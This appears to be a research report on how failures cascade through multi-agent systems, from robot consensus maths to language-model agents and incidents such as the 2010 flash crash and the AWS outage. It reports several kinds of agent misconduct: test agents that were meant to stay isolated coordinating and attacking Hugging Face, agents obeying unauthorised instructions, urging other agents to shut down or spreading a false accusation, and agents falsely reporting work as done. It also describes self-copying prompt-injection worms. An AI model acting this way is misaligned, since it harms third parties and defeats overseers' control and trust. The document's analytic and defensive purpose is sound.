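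The Laplacian's eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement would shrink if there were no delay. One eigenvalue is always zero, because agents that agree have nothing to correct. In the star, a disagreement between two workers shrinks at rate 1, since they communicate only through the coordinator. A disagreement between the coordinator and all three workers shrinks at rate 4.

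With a delay, the pattern that shrinks fastest is also the first to become unstable. The agents can reach agreement only if

τ < π / (2λₙ)

where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue. At this limit, each correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, which is just late enough to keep an oscillation going at constant size. With a longer delay, the oscillation grows.

If the gains are per second, the delay limit is about 0.39 seconds for both the star of four and a path of 20 agents connected in a line. When all 20 agents are linked to each other, λₙ is 20 and the limit falls to 0.08 seconds. This complete network has ten times as many links as the path and tolerates only a fifth of the delay.

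#### Too little and too much coupling

Below the delay limit, noise keeps the estimates moving around the group average. The covariance σᵢⱼ measures how far the deviations of agents *i* and *j* move together, and σᵢᵢ is agent *i*'s own variance. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula is

σᵢⱼ = (*b*²τ/2) Σₖ *F*(λₖτ) *q*ₖ(*i*) *q*ₖ(*j*)

*F*(*z*) = cos *z* / [*z*(1 − sin *z*)]

Here *b* is the size of the noise, and *q*ₖ(*i*) is how strongly agent *i* takes part in pattern *k*. The sum covers every pattern of disagreement. The variance factor *F* depends only on *z*, the eigenvalue times the delay. If the delay is fixed, doubling every gain doubles *z*.

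| Eigenvalue × delay (*z*) | Variance factor (*F*) | Typical deviation compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.90 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 1.41 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | 1.11 |
| 0.74 | 3.1 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | 8.3 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 18.8 | 2.48 |

Coupling works best at an intermediate strength. If it is too weak, noise pushes the agents apart faster than they can correct, and if it is too strong, they overshoot because they are responding to old disagreements. For two agents with a delay of 0.05 seconds, the best coupling gain is about 7.4 per second, and agreement becomes impossible at 15.7 per second.

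In a larger team, each pattern has its own optimal gain. In the path of 20, the fastest pattern shrinks about 160 times as fast as the slowest, so no single gain is best for both. In the complete network, all the patterns have the same eigenvalue, so one gain can be best for all of them. With links of strength 1 and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the complete network's *z* is 1.0, so weaker links would reduce the deviations. The path's largest *z* is about 0.2, so stronger links would reduce them there.

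Liu and colleagues prove that no way of coupling *n* agents can reduce any agent's variance below about 1.53*b*²τ(*n* − 1)/*n*. A designer who needs smaller deviations has to reduce the delay τ or the noise *b*.

### A risk index for each agent

The covariances also show what one agent's failure implies about the others. If agent *i* is a distance *y* from the group average, the expected deviation of agent *j* is

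(σᵢⱼ / σᵢᵢ) × *y*

and *j*'s remaining variance is σⱼⱼ − σᵢⱼ²/σᵢᵢ. The size of the noise cancels out of the correlation between two agents, as Liu, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Cascading Waves of Fluctuation in Time-delay Multi-agent Rendezvous*, noted for an earlier version of the model. Quieter sensors would make failures rarer without making the agents' deviations less correlated.

The next step is to calculate the Average Value-at-Risk of *j*'s deviation, ignoring its direction, for the worst 10% of cases consistent with what has been seen of *i*. If this tail mean is *E*, the index for agent *j* is

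(*sE* − *c*) / (*c* − *E*)

The index is zero if the tail mean *E* is no more than *c*/*s*, and infinite if *E* reaches the tolerance *c*. The analyst chooses the constant *s*, which sets how large *E* must be before the index rises above zero. With *c* = 4 and *s* = 1,000, a tail mean of 2 gives an index of about 1,000, and a tail mean of 3.6 gives about 9,000. The index can rank agents, but it isn't a probability, and twice the index doesn't mean twice the danger.

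#### Paths, cycles and complete networks

Liu and colleagues calculated the index for teams of 20 agents with a tolerance of 4 and a delay of 0.05. They report that risk on a path is concentrated around the failed agent and falls quickly with distance. In a cycle, where the path closes into a ring, risk falls equally in both directions. Linking each agent to more of its neighbours in the ring spread the risk more evenly. In a complete network, every remaining agent has the same index.

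Their formula gives a more complicated picture for the path. Suppose the agent at one end is 4 above the group average. With their settings, the results for some of the others are:

| Position on the path | Expected deviation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.36 | 5,300 |
| 5 | +1.72 | 760 |
| 9 | −0.02 | 8 |
| 15 | −1.66 | 720 |
| 20 | −2.14 | 1,200 |

The index falls until about the middle of the path, then rises again, because the model measures each agent's deviation from the group average and these deviations must add up to zero. If the agents at one end are above the average, those at the other end must be below it. The far end can therefore have a high index even if no failure has spread there.

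The same arithmetic explains the results for the complete network. If one agent is 4 above the average, the other 19 must together be 4 below it, or 0.21 each. Their index rises from about 0.5 to 56. If ten of the 20 agents are 4 above the average, the other ten are expected to be 4 below it, and their index is infinite. The team has split in two, which is a real failure to agree, but the index doesn't show that the first ten agents made the others fail.

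Liu and colleagues report that the central agent in a star network has the highest risk, but their formula contradicts this. If one outer agent is 4 above the average, the formula gives an index of about 9 for the central agent and 61 for each other outer agent. The central agent stays close to the average because it receives information from every outer agent.

The index is also hard to interpret causally. It describes where agent *j* is likely to be if noise alone has pushed agent *i* far from the group. In the complete network with these settings, the standard deviation is about 0.003, so a deviation of 4 is about 1,400 standard deviations, which noise would practically never produce. A broken clock might produce it, but an agent with a broken clock no longer follows the update rule, and its neighbours would keep moving towards its wrong estimate. Predicting their response would require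 a model of the broken agent.

The evidence for the index comes entirely from calculation and simulation. Liu and colleagues derived a lower limit on the index and found no violations among 3.8 million ordered pairs of agents in 10,000 random networks. This supports the algebra but doesn't show that real robots behave like the model. For pairs with negative covariance, the general limit is zero, so it gives a designer no information.

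#### Updating after another failure

When several agents have failed, the full calculation has to invert a table of the covariances among all of them. Repeating this after every new failure is slow in a large team. Liu and colleagues derive a shortcut that starts from the previous result. If agent *k* is the next to fail, the new expected deviation of agent *j* is

old expected deviation of *j* + *w* × (observed deviation of *k* − expected deviation of *k*)

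The weight *w* is the covariance of *j* and *k* divided by the variance of *k*, both given the earlier failures. The variance of *j* falls by *w* times that covariance. If *k* is exactly where the model predicted, the expected deviation of *j* doesn't change.

Suppose one agent in the complete network of 20 is 4 above the average, so the expected deviation of each of the others is −0.21. If a second agent is also 4 above the average, that is 4.21 more than expected. The other 18 agents together must offset this difference, so the weight is −1/18 and the expected deviation of each becomes −0.21 − 4.21/18, or −0.44. The full calculation gives the same answer. A monitoring program could use this shortcut to update the index while a team is working, if it knows the links, the delay and the noise.

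### When the delay and noise are uncertain

Those inputs are usually estimates. In *Distributionally Robust Cascading Risk in Multi-Agent Rendezvous*, Pandey and Motee (2025) calculate the worst-case risk when the noise, the delay or the link strengths are uncertain. They treat each source of uncertainty separately and translate it into a range of possible covariances. Their index is the largest expected deviation of agent *j* within that range, given that agent *i* has failed, minus the tolerance, or zero if the result is negative. The expected deviation is the mean over all cases, whereas the index of Liu and colleagues uses the mean of the worst 10%.

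Using a range of delays instead of a single estimate matters most near the delay limit. At *z* = 1.4, a delay 5% longer than expected raises the variance of that pattern by about 70%, while one 5% shorter lowers it by about 29%. At *z* = 0.5, a delay 5% longer raises the variance by only about 3%. An operator who relies on the best estimate of the delay could therefore greatly underestimate the risk in a strongly coupled team.

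Pandey and Motee calculated their index for 21 agents with 5% uncertainty. When the noise was uncertain, the index in a path network was higher both near the failed agent and far from it, which fits the rise at the far end in the table above. In a complete network with a delay, strengthening the links first lowered the worst-case risk and then raised it. Without a delay, better-connected networks had lower risk.

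When the delay or the link strengths are uncertain, this caution can make the worst-case index a poor guide to which agent will fail next. The calculation allows for almost any correlation between two agents, although a 5% change in delay would usually alter the correlation far less. In a cycle, every agent gets the same index regardless of its distance from the failed agent, and on a path the index even rises with that distance. The index may still help a designer choose a safe margin for the whole team.

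The choice of tolerance also affects what counts as a cascade. Pandey and Motee set it at 0.1, but the typical deviation in their complete network is about 1.1 before any agent has failed. Ordinary noise already gives every agent in that network a positive index, so a positive value doesn't by itself indicate a cascade. The method covers only a single failed agent, and they leave multiple failures to future work.

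## Errors and attacks among language-model agents

Language-model agents mostly exchange text, whereas robots in a team exchange measurements. A language model generates its output from its context, which is all the text it receives for a task, including instructions, documents and messages from other agents. When one agent's output enters another's context, the second agent can reason from a false claim in it, which spreads the error even though every program is working normally.

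Suppose one agent wrongly reports that a company's sales data has moved to a new address. A second agent writes a program that reads from that address. A third compares the program with the report, finds that they match, and approves the program. The review increases confidence in the address without adding evidence, because it relies on the same false report.

Instructions can spread the same way. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) explains that applications built on language models can't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. An agent may therefore follow an instruction from a stranger.

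Teams of agents can also approve bad work when nobody has deliberately introduced a fault. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents building a file-transfer tool. A reviewing agent asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The testing agent instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them.

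### Errors that build up and errors that shrink

If each of five agents in a pipeline does its step correctly 90% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the result is right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With 20 agents, it is right 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that no agent repairs an earlier mistake.

Even imperfect correction can greatly limit the buildup of errors. Suppose an agent that receives an error repairs it half the time, while an agent that receives correct work spoils it 10% of the time. After five steps, about 84% of results are right. The share never falls below 83%, however long the pipeline is, because at about that level agents repair errors as often as they introduce them.

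In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in chains of agents that revised each other's answers. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and black holes. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less support for its claims. They scored factual accuracy separately.

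| Chain | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Accuracy, first agent | Accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Unsupported content shrank along the chain, but accuracy also fell slightly. The researchers followed single claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, passed on 21% as errors and made 7% worse. They deleted 11% and spoiled 4% that had been correct. Deleting a doubtful claim improves the hallucination score but can leave the reader with less information.

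Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. Judging by the average scores, GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order in a further test, three-agent chains scored 0.263 and 0.271 with LLaMA-3-70B last, and 0.326 and 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 still scored better in last place than in first, so revision seems to account for a little more than half of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272.

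A single agent that retrieved reference documents before answering had an accuracy of 0.815, higher than any agent in the main chains, although its hallucination score of 0.352 was worse than the three-agent chain's. Jamshidi and colleagues describe chains of five and seven agents but report no figures for them, so it is unclear whether errors keep shrinking in longer chains.

### A model of adoption

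An agent asked to revise an answer has a reason to look for mistakes, but agents in a working team more often build on what they receive. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted single claims in such teams and counted how many agents adopted them. An agent has adopted a claim if its output states the claim or reaches a conclusion that would not hold without it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count.

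In their model, *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. The next value is

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The transmission rate β is the chance that one adopter's message convinces a reader, and the recovery rate δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim. For example, suppose β is 0.37 and an agent reads messages from three colleagues who have all adopted the claim. Each message fails to convince with probability 0.63, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%.

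This is the contact rule with recovery, whose early growth factor is 1 − δ + βλ. Xie and colleagues express the condition for growth as a risk ratio, βλ/δ, with values above 1 indicating growth.

They estimated β and δ for teams of five agents, running 20 trials of five rounds for each layout. They planted a random codeword instead of a false claim and counted an agent as an adopter if it repeated the codeword exactly. The spectral radii and ratios below follow from their layouts and fitted values.

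| Layout | β | δ | Spectral radius (λ) | Risk ratio (βλ/δ) | Agents that adopted by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | Undefined | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with occasional backward links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0, or at least 1 | 0, or at least 42.5 | 82% |
| Complete network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 59 | 98% |

The ratio is of little use when recovery (δ) is this close to zero. For the star, δ is zero and the ratio is undefined, and elsewhere the ratio depends on tiny differences in δ. The final search for the best values used steps of 0.01. Raising δ by one step in the complete network would lower its ratio from 59 to 42 but hardly change the spread itself.

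Xie and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend comparing βλ with δ directly in such cases, but that comparison also fails for the chain. According to their appendix, every link in it runs forwards, so λ is 0, as in the ten-program chain. The growth factor is then 0.995, so the codeword should slowly disappear, yet 92% of agents adopted it. Adding up the paths from the first agent, with a 0.92 chance per link, gives a much better estimate: an average of 4.3 of the five agents, or 85%, adopt the codeword.

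A single backward link raises a one-way chain's spectral radius from 0 to 1. The chain with occasional backward links could therefore have a far higher risk ratio than the one-way chain, even though slightly fewer of its agents adopted the codeword.

The fitted curves were close to the observed ones, with a typical error of three to seven percentage points. However, the fit starts every agent at the average adoption level after the first round, so it tests how the average rises, not how the codeword travels between agents. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to false claims in real tasks, the typical error was about 17 points. Transmission rates also differed between teams with the same layout (0.22 and 0.47 in two star-shaped teams), so a value of β from one system may be a poor estimate for another.

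### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested it in six popular software frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents per team. The notice carried more authority than a message from another agent would.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the false notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, adoption averaged 89%. Several teams included a reviewer, so having one agent check the work didn't reliably stop the error. A reviewer that sees only the other agents' work may have no evidence against a claim they all share.

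Where the error started mattered greatly in the two frameworks with a star layout, CrewAI and LangGraph:

| Framework | Adoption when the coordinator received the error | Adoption when a worker received it |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

In a team of four, a run in which only the worker adopted the error would count as 25%. The averages were lower, which suggests that the worker often did not adopt the error, unless the measure excludes that worker. Any error from a worker also had to pass through the coordinator, which could ignore it.

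Xie and colleagues explain the difference with the network's main eigenvector, which weights each node by how strongly a disturbance there feeds early growth. In a four-node star, the coordinator's weight is 1.73 times a worker's. The theory correctly predicts that the coordinator is the more dangerous position, but its ratio is far below the observed ratios of 6.3 and 10.3.

The evidence on late correction is weaker. When Xie and colleagues corrected an error at step 2, 4 or 6, it had already affected an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. They take this as a sign that a team becomes harder to correct over time, but the measure counts only the errors that built up before the correction, so it would rise even if every correction worked immediately. The results do show that correcting an error later leaves more work to check and perhaps redo.

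### Checking messages between agents

An outside attacker usually can't plant a claim with this much authority, so Xie and colleagues also tested claims that arrived through ordinary messages. Undisguised claims rarely reached the final result, except in one framework on maths problems, where 46.7% of runs ended with the false claim. When they disguised a claim's purpose, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph has the same star layout as CrewAI but was among the most vulnerable, so layout alone doesn't determine the risk.

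One proposed safeguard checks every message between agents. It splits a message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that the record supports and returns claims that contradict the record to the sender for correction. If the sender can't fix a contradiction after a few attempts, the safeguard removes the claim. When the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the safeguard either forwards it with a warning or looks for outside evidence, depending on its mode.

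Xie and colleagues compared this safeguard with three others. They also counted the tokens (words and parts of words) that the language models processed.

| Safeguard | Runs without an infected result | Runs with a usable, uninfected result | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| A general safety filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
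| Limits on which agent can act next | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Claim checking, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Claim checking, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The safety filter and the limits on agents' turns prevented many infections, but mainly because they stopped the team from finishing. Claim checking let most teams keep working. Its strictest mode gained five percentage points over the fastest but used almost three times as many tokens.

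The abstract's claim that checking prevents final infection in "at least 89% of runs" is based on an average across nine combinations of framework and attack style in the fastest mode. The lowest result was 58%. Three of the nine combinations used plainly inserted claims, which seldom succeed even without a safeguard. The average for the other six is about 86%. The checker also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it may do worse when no prepared source covers a claim.

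Detecting errors had almost no effect unless the system acted on them. When the researchers removed the step that blocks claims or sends them back, only 3% of runs ended without an infected result, compared with 2% when they used no safeguard. The checker still used many tokens to find errors that it then let through.

The growth test also has a limit for tasks that end after a few rounds, because the speed of growth can matter more than whether the growth factor is above 1. In LangGraph, the safeguard's fastest mode cut the fitted transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of adopters from 80% to 18%. But the fitted recovery rate was zero, so the growth factor stayed above 1, falling only from 1.65 to 1.12. Over five rounds with an unlimited supply of agents, the number of adopters would grow about 12-fold without the safeguard and 1.8-fold with it.

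### Layout and type of failure

Planted claims test one kind of failure, but teams of agents also ignore feedback, lose information or skip checks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined 851 records of runs from a public collection, in which each record carries labels for up to 14 types of failure. They found that failure types differed between layouts:

- In pipelines, information tended to disappear as one agent handed work to the next.
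- In teams with a central coordinator, failures were concentrated in the checking of results.
- In teams that shared one pool of messages, agents tended to drift from the original specification or contradict each other.

The statistical association is very strong (χ² = 409.9), but its cause is uncertain. The records come from three frameworks, each with only one layout, so other features of the software could explain the differences. A record can also have several labels, but the test assumes independent observations, so the reported probability of a chance result, around 10⁻⁷⁰, is too precise to take literally.

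Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of layout from that of framework with 408 further runs, building all four layouts in one framework. They report that the patterns were "qualitatively consistent", which makes a link between layout and failure plausible, but they give no figures for how strong the link is when the framework is the same.

Researchers can interpret the same system's layout differently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues classify the framework MetaGPT as a shared message pool, while Xie and colleagues treat it as a chain. For a team of four, the spectral radius is 0 in a one-way chain and 3 in a pool where every agent reads every other agent's messages. An index based on the network could therefore rate the same software as safe or dangerous, depending on which layout is used.

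A program by Liu, Zhang and colleagues used message logs to identify the declared layout correctly in 94% of 851 records. It was right in 76% of the 408 runs from a single framework, where it couldn't rely on clues about the software.

Identifying the type of failure was harder. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a small language model scored 0.17 when given only the records and 0.35 when also given the layout and typical failure patterns. The same additions raised a stronger model's score only from 0.37 to 0.40. Automatic labels this unreliable are a poor basis for estimating how often one kind of failure leads to another.

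### Instructions that copy themselves

In 2024, several research groups showed that instructions can copy themselves from one language-model application to another. Such an instruction makes an agent reproduce it in a form that reaches other agents, so it resembles a computer worm more than an ordinary mistake. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an early project, Morris II, with showing that these instructions can cause worm-like cascades, and *Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, with showing that they can spread through direct messages between language models. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), Lee and Tiwari found that the spread followed epidemic patterns and could start from a single compromised agent.

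In the same year, Gu, Zheng and colleagues published *Agent Smith*, which *Mind Viruses* (2026) cites. They claimed in the title that one planted input could compromise a million agents "exponentially fast". A large population is a weak defence against exponential growth. If the number of compromised agents doubles every round, one becomes a million in 20 rounds. Growth slows only once most contacts are with agents already compromised.

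More recently, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports that worms spread across different production frameworks without human action. It also finds that reading can be more dangerous than writing. An agent may act on text it has only read, so a shared file can affect an agent that has no permission to edit it. Traditional security often concentrates on who can change data.

Contamination can occur without an attacker. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a 2026 study of accidental contamination between users of agents that share stored information. The paper also distinguishes text that persists and affects one agent's later behaviour from text that is repeatedly passed between independent assistants. Persistence alone can cause lasting damage, but a cascade also requires transmission.

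*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which cites the July 2026 intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face, extends the epidemic approach to include recovery and mutation. Mutation is a difference from the codeword experiments, since agents often paraphrase what they read. Paraphrasing may weaken an instruction until it stops working or make it harder for a filter to recognise.

### Live agents over two weeks

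Most of these experiments give short tasks to teams of agents that the researchers set up for one test. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead observed six agents that ran continuously and had email, chat accounts and memory that lasted between conversations. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks, and many tried to make them fail.

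Shapira and colleagues describe one case in which an agent accepted instructions from someone with no authority over it. The agent removed people from a chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the source of the harmful instructions with another agent without being asked. They don't report that any other agent shut down, so the case shows an attempt to spread the failure rather than a completed cascade.

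After the two weeks, a researcher without authority persuaded an agent to spread a false accusation against a named person. The agent emailed its contacts, and several people asked about the message within minutes. It also tried to post the accusation on a social network for AI agents, but its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. The false claim mainly reached people, and a map of only the links between agents would have left them out.

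Another agent resisted, refusing every version of a harmful message that a researcher wanted it to broadcast to other agents. In a separate case, one agent warned a second that a researcher's request looked like manipulation, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Links between agents can carry warnings as well as harmful instructions, much as communication links in the Polish grid model carried both failures and useful commands.

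Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. Neither the successful attacks nor the agents' refusals reliably measure how safe the agents are. Several researchers failed with one type of attack before someone found a version that worked.

The study also gives little information about how fast errors spread. People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when the researchers had told them to act on their own. An unattended system with working schedules could pass on an error much faster, but it would also lack the people who noticed some of these failures.

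### From test teams to ordinary deployments

The rate of cascades in ordinary use depends on how often a suitable error occurs and how likely it is to spread. These experiments plant the error, so they measure only how likely it is to spread. Suppose an agent makes a plausible error that is hard to check in one task out of 100. If such errors always spread to the whole team, as the false notice usually did, 1% of tasks end in a shared false belief. If they spread only 5% of the time, which is closer to the results for plainly inserted claims, 0.05% of tasks do.

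Errors that could start a cascade also occur without an attacker. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the system showed it was not. Another agent could easily rely on such a report. But accidental errors may be easier to catch than the false notice, which Xie and colleagues chose because it was plausible and gave special authority. In the grok-4.3 experiment by Niu, Shu and Zhao, agents rejected a neighbour's false report whenever they had a source with a higher stated reliability.

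The small size of the teams also limits what 100% adoption means, since in a team of three only two other agents have to adopt the error. The result doesn't show whether an error would spread beyond the first small group or reach 100 agents. Xie and colleagues also don't name the language model behind their agents, so it is hard to tell whether newer models would behave differently.

The tests could understate the risk. Their tasks end after a few rounds, but a deployed agent may keep a false note in its memory and use it again weeks later. The adoption model also assumes that each message has an independent chance of convincing its reader. If all agents run on the same language model, a claim that convinces one is more likely to convince the others, so outcomes may be more extreme than one would expect from the average.

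For now, the results for star networks may be the most relevant to ordinary use, because coding agents with workers were among the few connected agents that Reid and colleagues found. The CrewAI and LangGraph results suggest checking the coordinator's claims first in such teams. Those results don't cover shared files, through which a worker's error could reach other agents without going through the coordinator.

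Message logs from deployed systems could supply the missing rates. Xie and colleagues' claim checker can also run on old logs, tracing a claim back to the agent that introduced it and forward to those that repeated it. With enough logs from ordinary work, researchers could count how often false claims arise and how many agents adopt each one. They would still need independent evidence of which claims were false, because agents can agree on a false claim.

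## Recorded cascades among automated systems

Investigators have reconstructed the cascades behind a stock-market crash, a cloud outage, a fleet of stalled taxis and an intrusion by AI agents. They had to work out what triggered each cascade and how the systems were linked, often from records that belong to the company involved. Researchers who test language-model agents in a laboratory choose the trigger and the links themselves.

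### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the regulators of US futures markets (the CFTC) and share trading (the SEC), identified the trigger as one large sale of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to Financial Planning's *Algorithm Set Off Flash Crash*, the asset manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm.

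The firm used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. Such a rule normally keeps a sale small relative to the market, but high volume doesn't always mean many willing buyers. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. The CFTC and SEC found that in one 14-second period, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Every resale added to the volume, so the selling program sped up.

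If each contract the program sells changes hands *v* times within the next minute, counting the first sale, those trades make the program sell 0.09*v* more contracts in the minute after that for each one it sold. This number acts as a reproduction number, so the feedback would sustain itself if it exceeded 1, which happens when each contract changes hands more than 11 times. In practice, trading by everyone else also made the program sell more. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

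The fall spread from futures to shares because some traders buy one and sell the other whenever their prices diverge. Many automated traders then paused because prices were moving so fast, which left few buyers. The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, but investors who had sold at less extreme prices were left with their losses.

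An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. Buyers returned and prices began to rise even though the program kept selling for about five more minutes, so the sale alone doesn't explain the crash.

The causes of the 2010 flash crash were disputed for years. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them. They alleged that his large sell orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, which fits the view that they amplified the crash but did not start it.

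### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage that affected most services in its Northern Virginia region. InfoQ (2025) reports that the trigger was a hidden defect in the automated management of DNS, the directory that turns a service's name into network addresses. The defect cut off access to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

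AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage caused by a conflict between two copies of the same program. One program plans which addresses the directory should list, and three copies of a second program apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Because the copies work independently, one that was running unusually slowly was able to apply an old plan after another copy had applied a newer one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation couldn't repair the entry, so engineers repaired it by hand.

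The failure spread because other services needed DynamoDB. AWS could not start new virtual servers, and services that run customers' code also had errors. DynamoDB recovered in less than three hours, but the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours, so roughly 80% of the outage came after engineers had repaired the first failure.

The recovery itself caused an overload, because the system that manages virtual servers had lost regular contact with many physical machines and tried to restore it with all of them at once. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose such a system can complete 100 requests a minute and abandons any that take longer than ten minutes. If it works on 500 at once, they all finish in five minutes, but if it works on 5,000 at once, each would need 50 minutes, so they all expire. AWS describes the same kind of collapse, in which requests timed out and joined the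 queue again.

Once new virtual servers could start, their network settings arrived late. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, tested some of them before their settings arrived, marked them unhealthy and removed working capacity. AWS engineers resolved both problems by limiting incoming work, restarting parts of the system and turning off the automatic removals. Thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down, including Signal and Snapchat, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter.

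### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic lights, as eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) reports. Some of the driverless taxis that the company Waymo runs in the city stopped in the street, which did not require any of them to break down.

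Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a power cut caused a spike in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for answers.

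This queue coupled cars that had no other link, because each request lengthened the wait for every car behind it. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits ten minutes for an answer. At 50 requests a minute, almost no queue would form. A fleet can therefore work well on ordinary days and still stall when many cars need help at once.

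Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to another possible cause, the loss of cellular networks in the power cut. If cars lost contact with remote staff, more staff would not have helped. Waymo's explanation doesn't rule out lost contact for some of the cars.

The stalled cars also made traffic worse, although it is unclear by how much. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights, an explanation that serves its interests. It says its cars successfully crossed 7,000 dark signals, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of stalls. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, report that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

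Waymo stopped the cascade by suspending its service. It retrieved the stalled cars with help from city officials (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and promised a software update to make its cars hesitate less during power cuts.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models by giving tens of thousands of agents separate tasks. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one of them had set up. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by investigators at METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

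The trigger was a request for help from an agent whose task was impossible. Many other agents had the same problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on the same internal model. They were therefore likely to respond similarly even before they could influence each other.

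#### How participation spread

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board. If growth had continued at that rate, about 2,800 would have posted after six hours, but only 76 had. Wijk and colleagues found that many later participants came from new groups of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The final count of 1,200 therefore reflects both the launch of new agents and spread among those already running.

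The attack grew out of an attempt to learn how the test was scored. On 11 July, one agent reported that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced the result. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

Cascade size depends heavily on which agents count as nodes. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the board but at most 3.5% of all agents in the tests, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000.

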